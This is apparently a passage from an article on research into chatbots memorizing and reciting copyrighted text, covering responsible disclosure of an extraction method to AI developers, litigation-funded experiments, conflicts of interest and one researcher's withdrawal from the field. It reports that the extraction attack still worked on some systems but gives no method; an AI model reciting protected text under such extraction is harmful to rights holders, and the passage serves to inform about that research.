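Ahmed and colleagues gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI 90 days' notice, following the practice of security researchers. All but xAI acknowledged it. When the period ended, the extraction method still worked on some of the companies' systems.

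Once a researcher has shown a developer that its chatbot recites a particular novel, the developer will have trouble claiming that it didn't know. The developer therefore has a reason to fix the problem quickly, but also a reason to discourage people from looking for such problems.

### Effects on researchers

The lawsuits have made research on memorization more valuable but harder to do calmly. Litigants have paid for experiments that few universities could afford, such as the publishers' test with 250 million prompts, and experts have gained access to models that aren't public. But protective orders and redactions keep most of the results out of the scientific literature, so other researchers can't check or build on them.

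The money also makes published work harder to trust. Cooper thinks experts should take part in these cases because courts need people who can explain the technical facts, but that they should at least disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. OpenAI, for example, has complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers secretly funded a study they cited. Readers who later learn of an undisclosed payment will reasonably wonder which results the researchers left out, even if the published measurements are correct.

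Cooper first raised concerns about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* privately with its lead author in March 2026, before the paper was public. Cooper was reluctant to criticize a student's work openly and did so only after enquiries from plaintiffs. In an ordinary scientific dispute, the two sides might have spent a year running better controls, but here a lawyer could have put the disputed figure in a complaint before they finished.

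In the same note, Cooper said that they were stepping back, for now, from starting new work on memorization and copyright. The reasons were the time it took to correct misconceptions, the anger on all sides, and papers written to help one side win. Nobody had threatened Cooper with a lawsuit, and no company appears to have caused the decision, though it would suit a company that wanted fewer tests of its models. Cooper still answers questions about extraction by email, but gets so many that replies can be slow.
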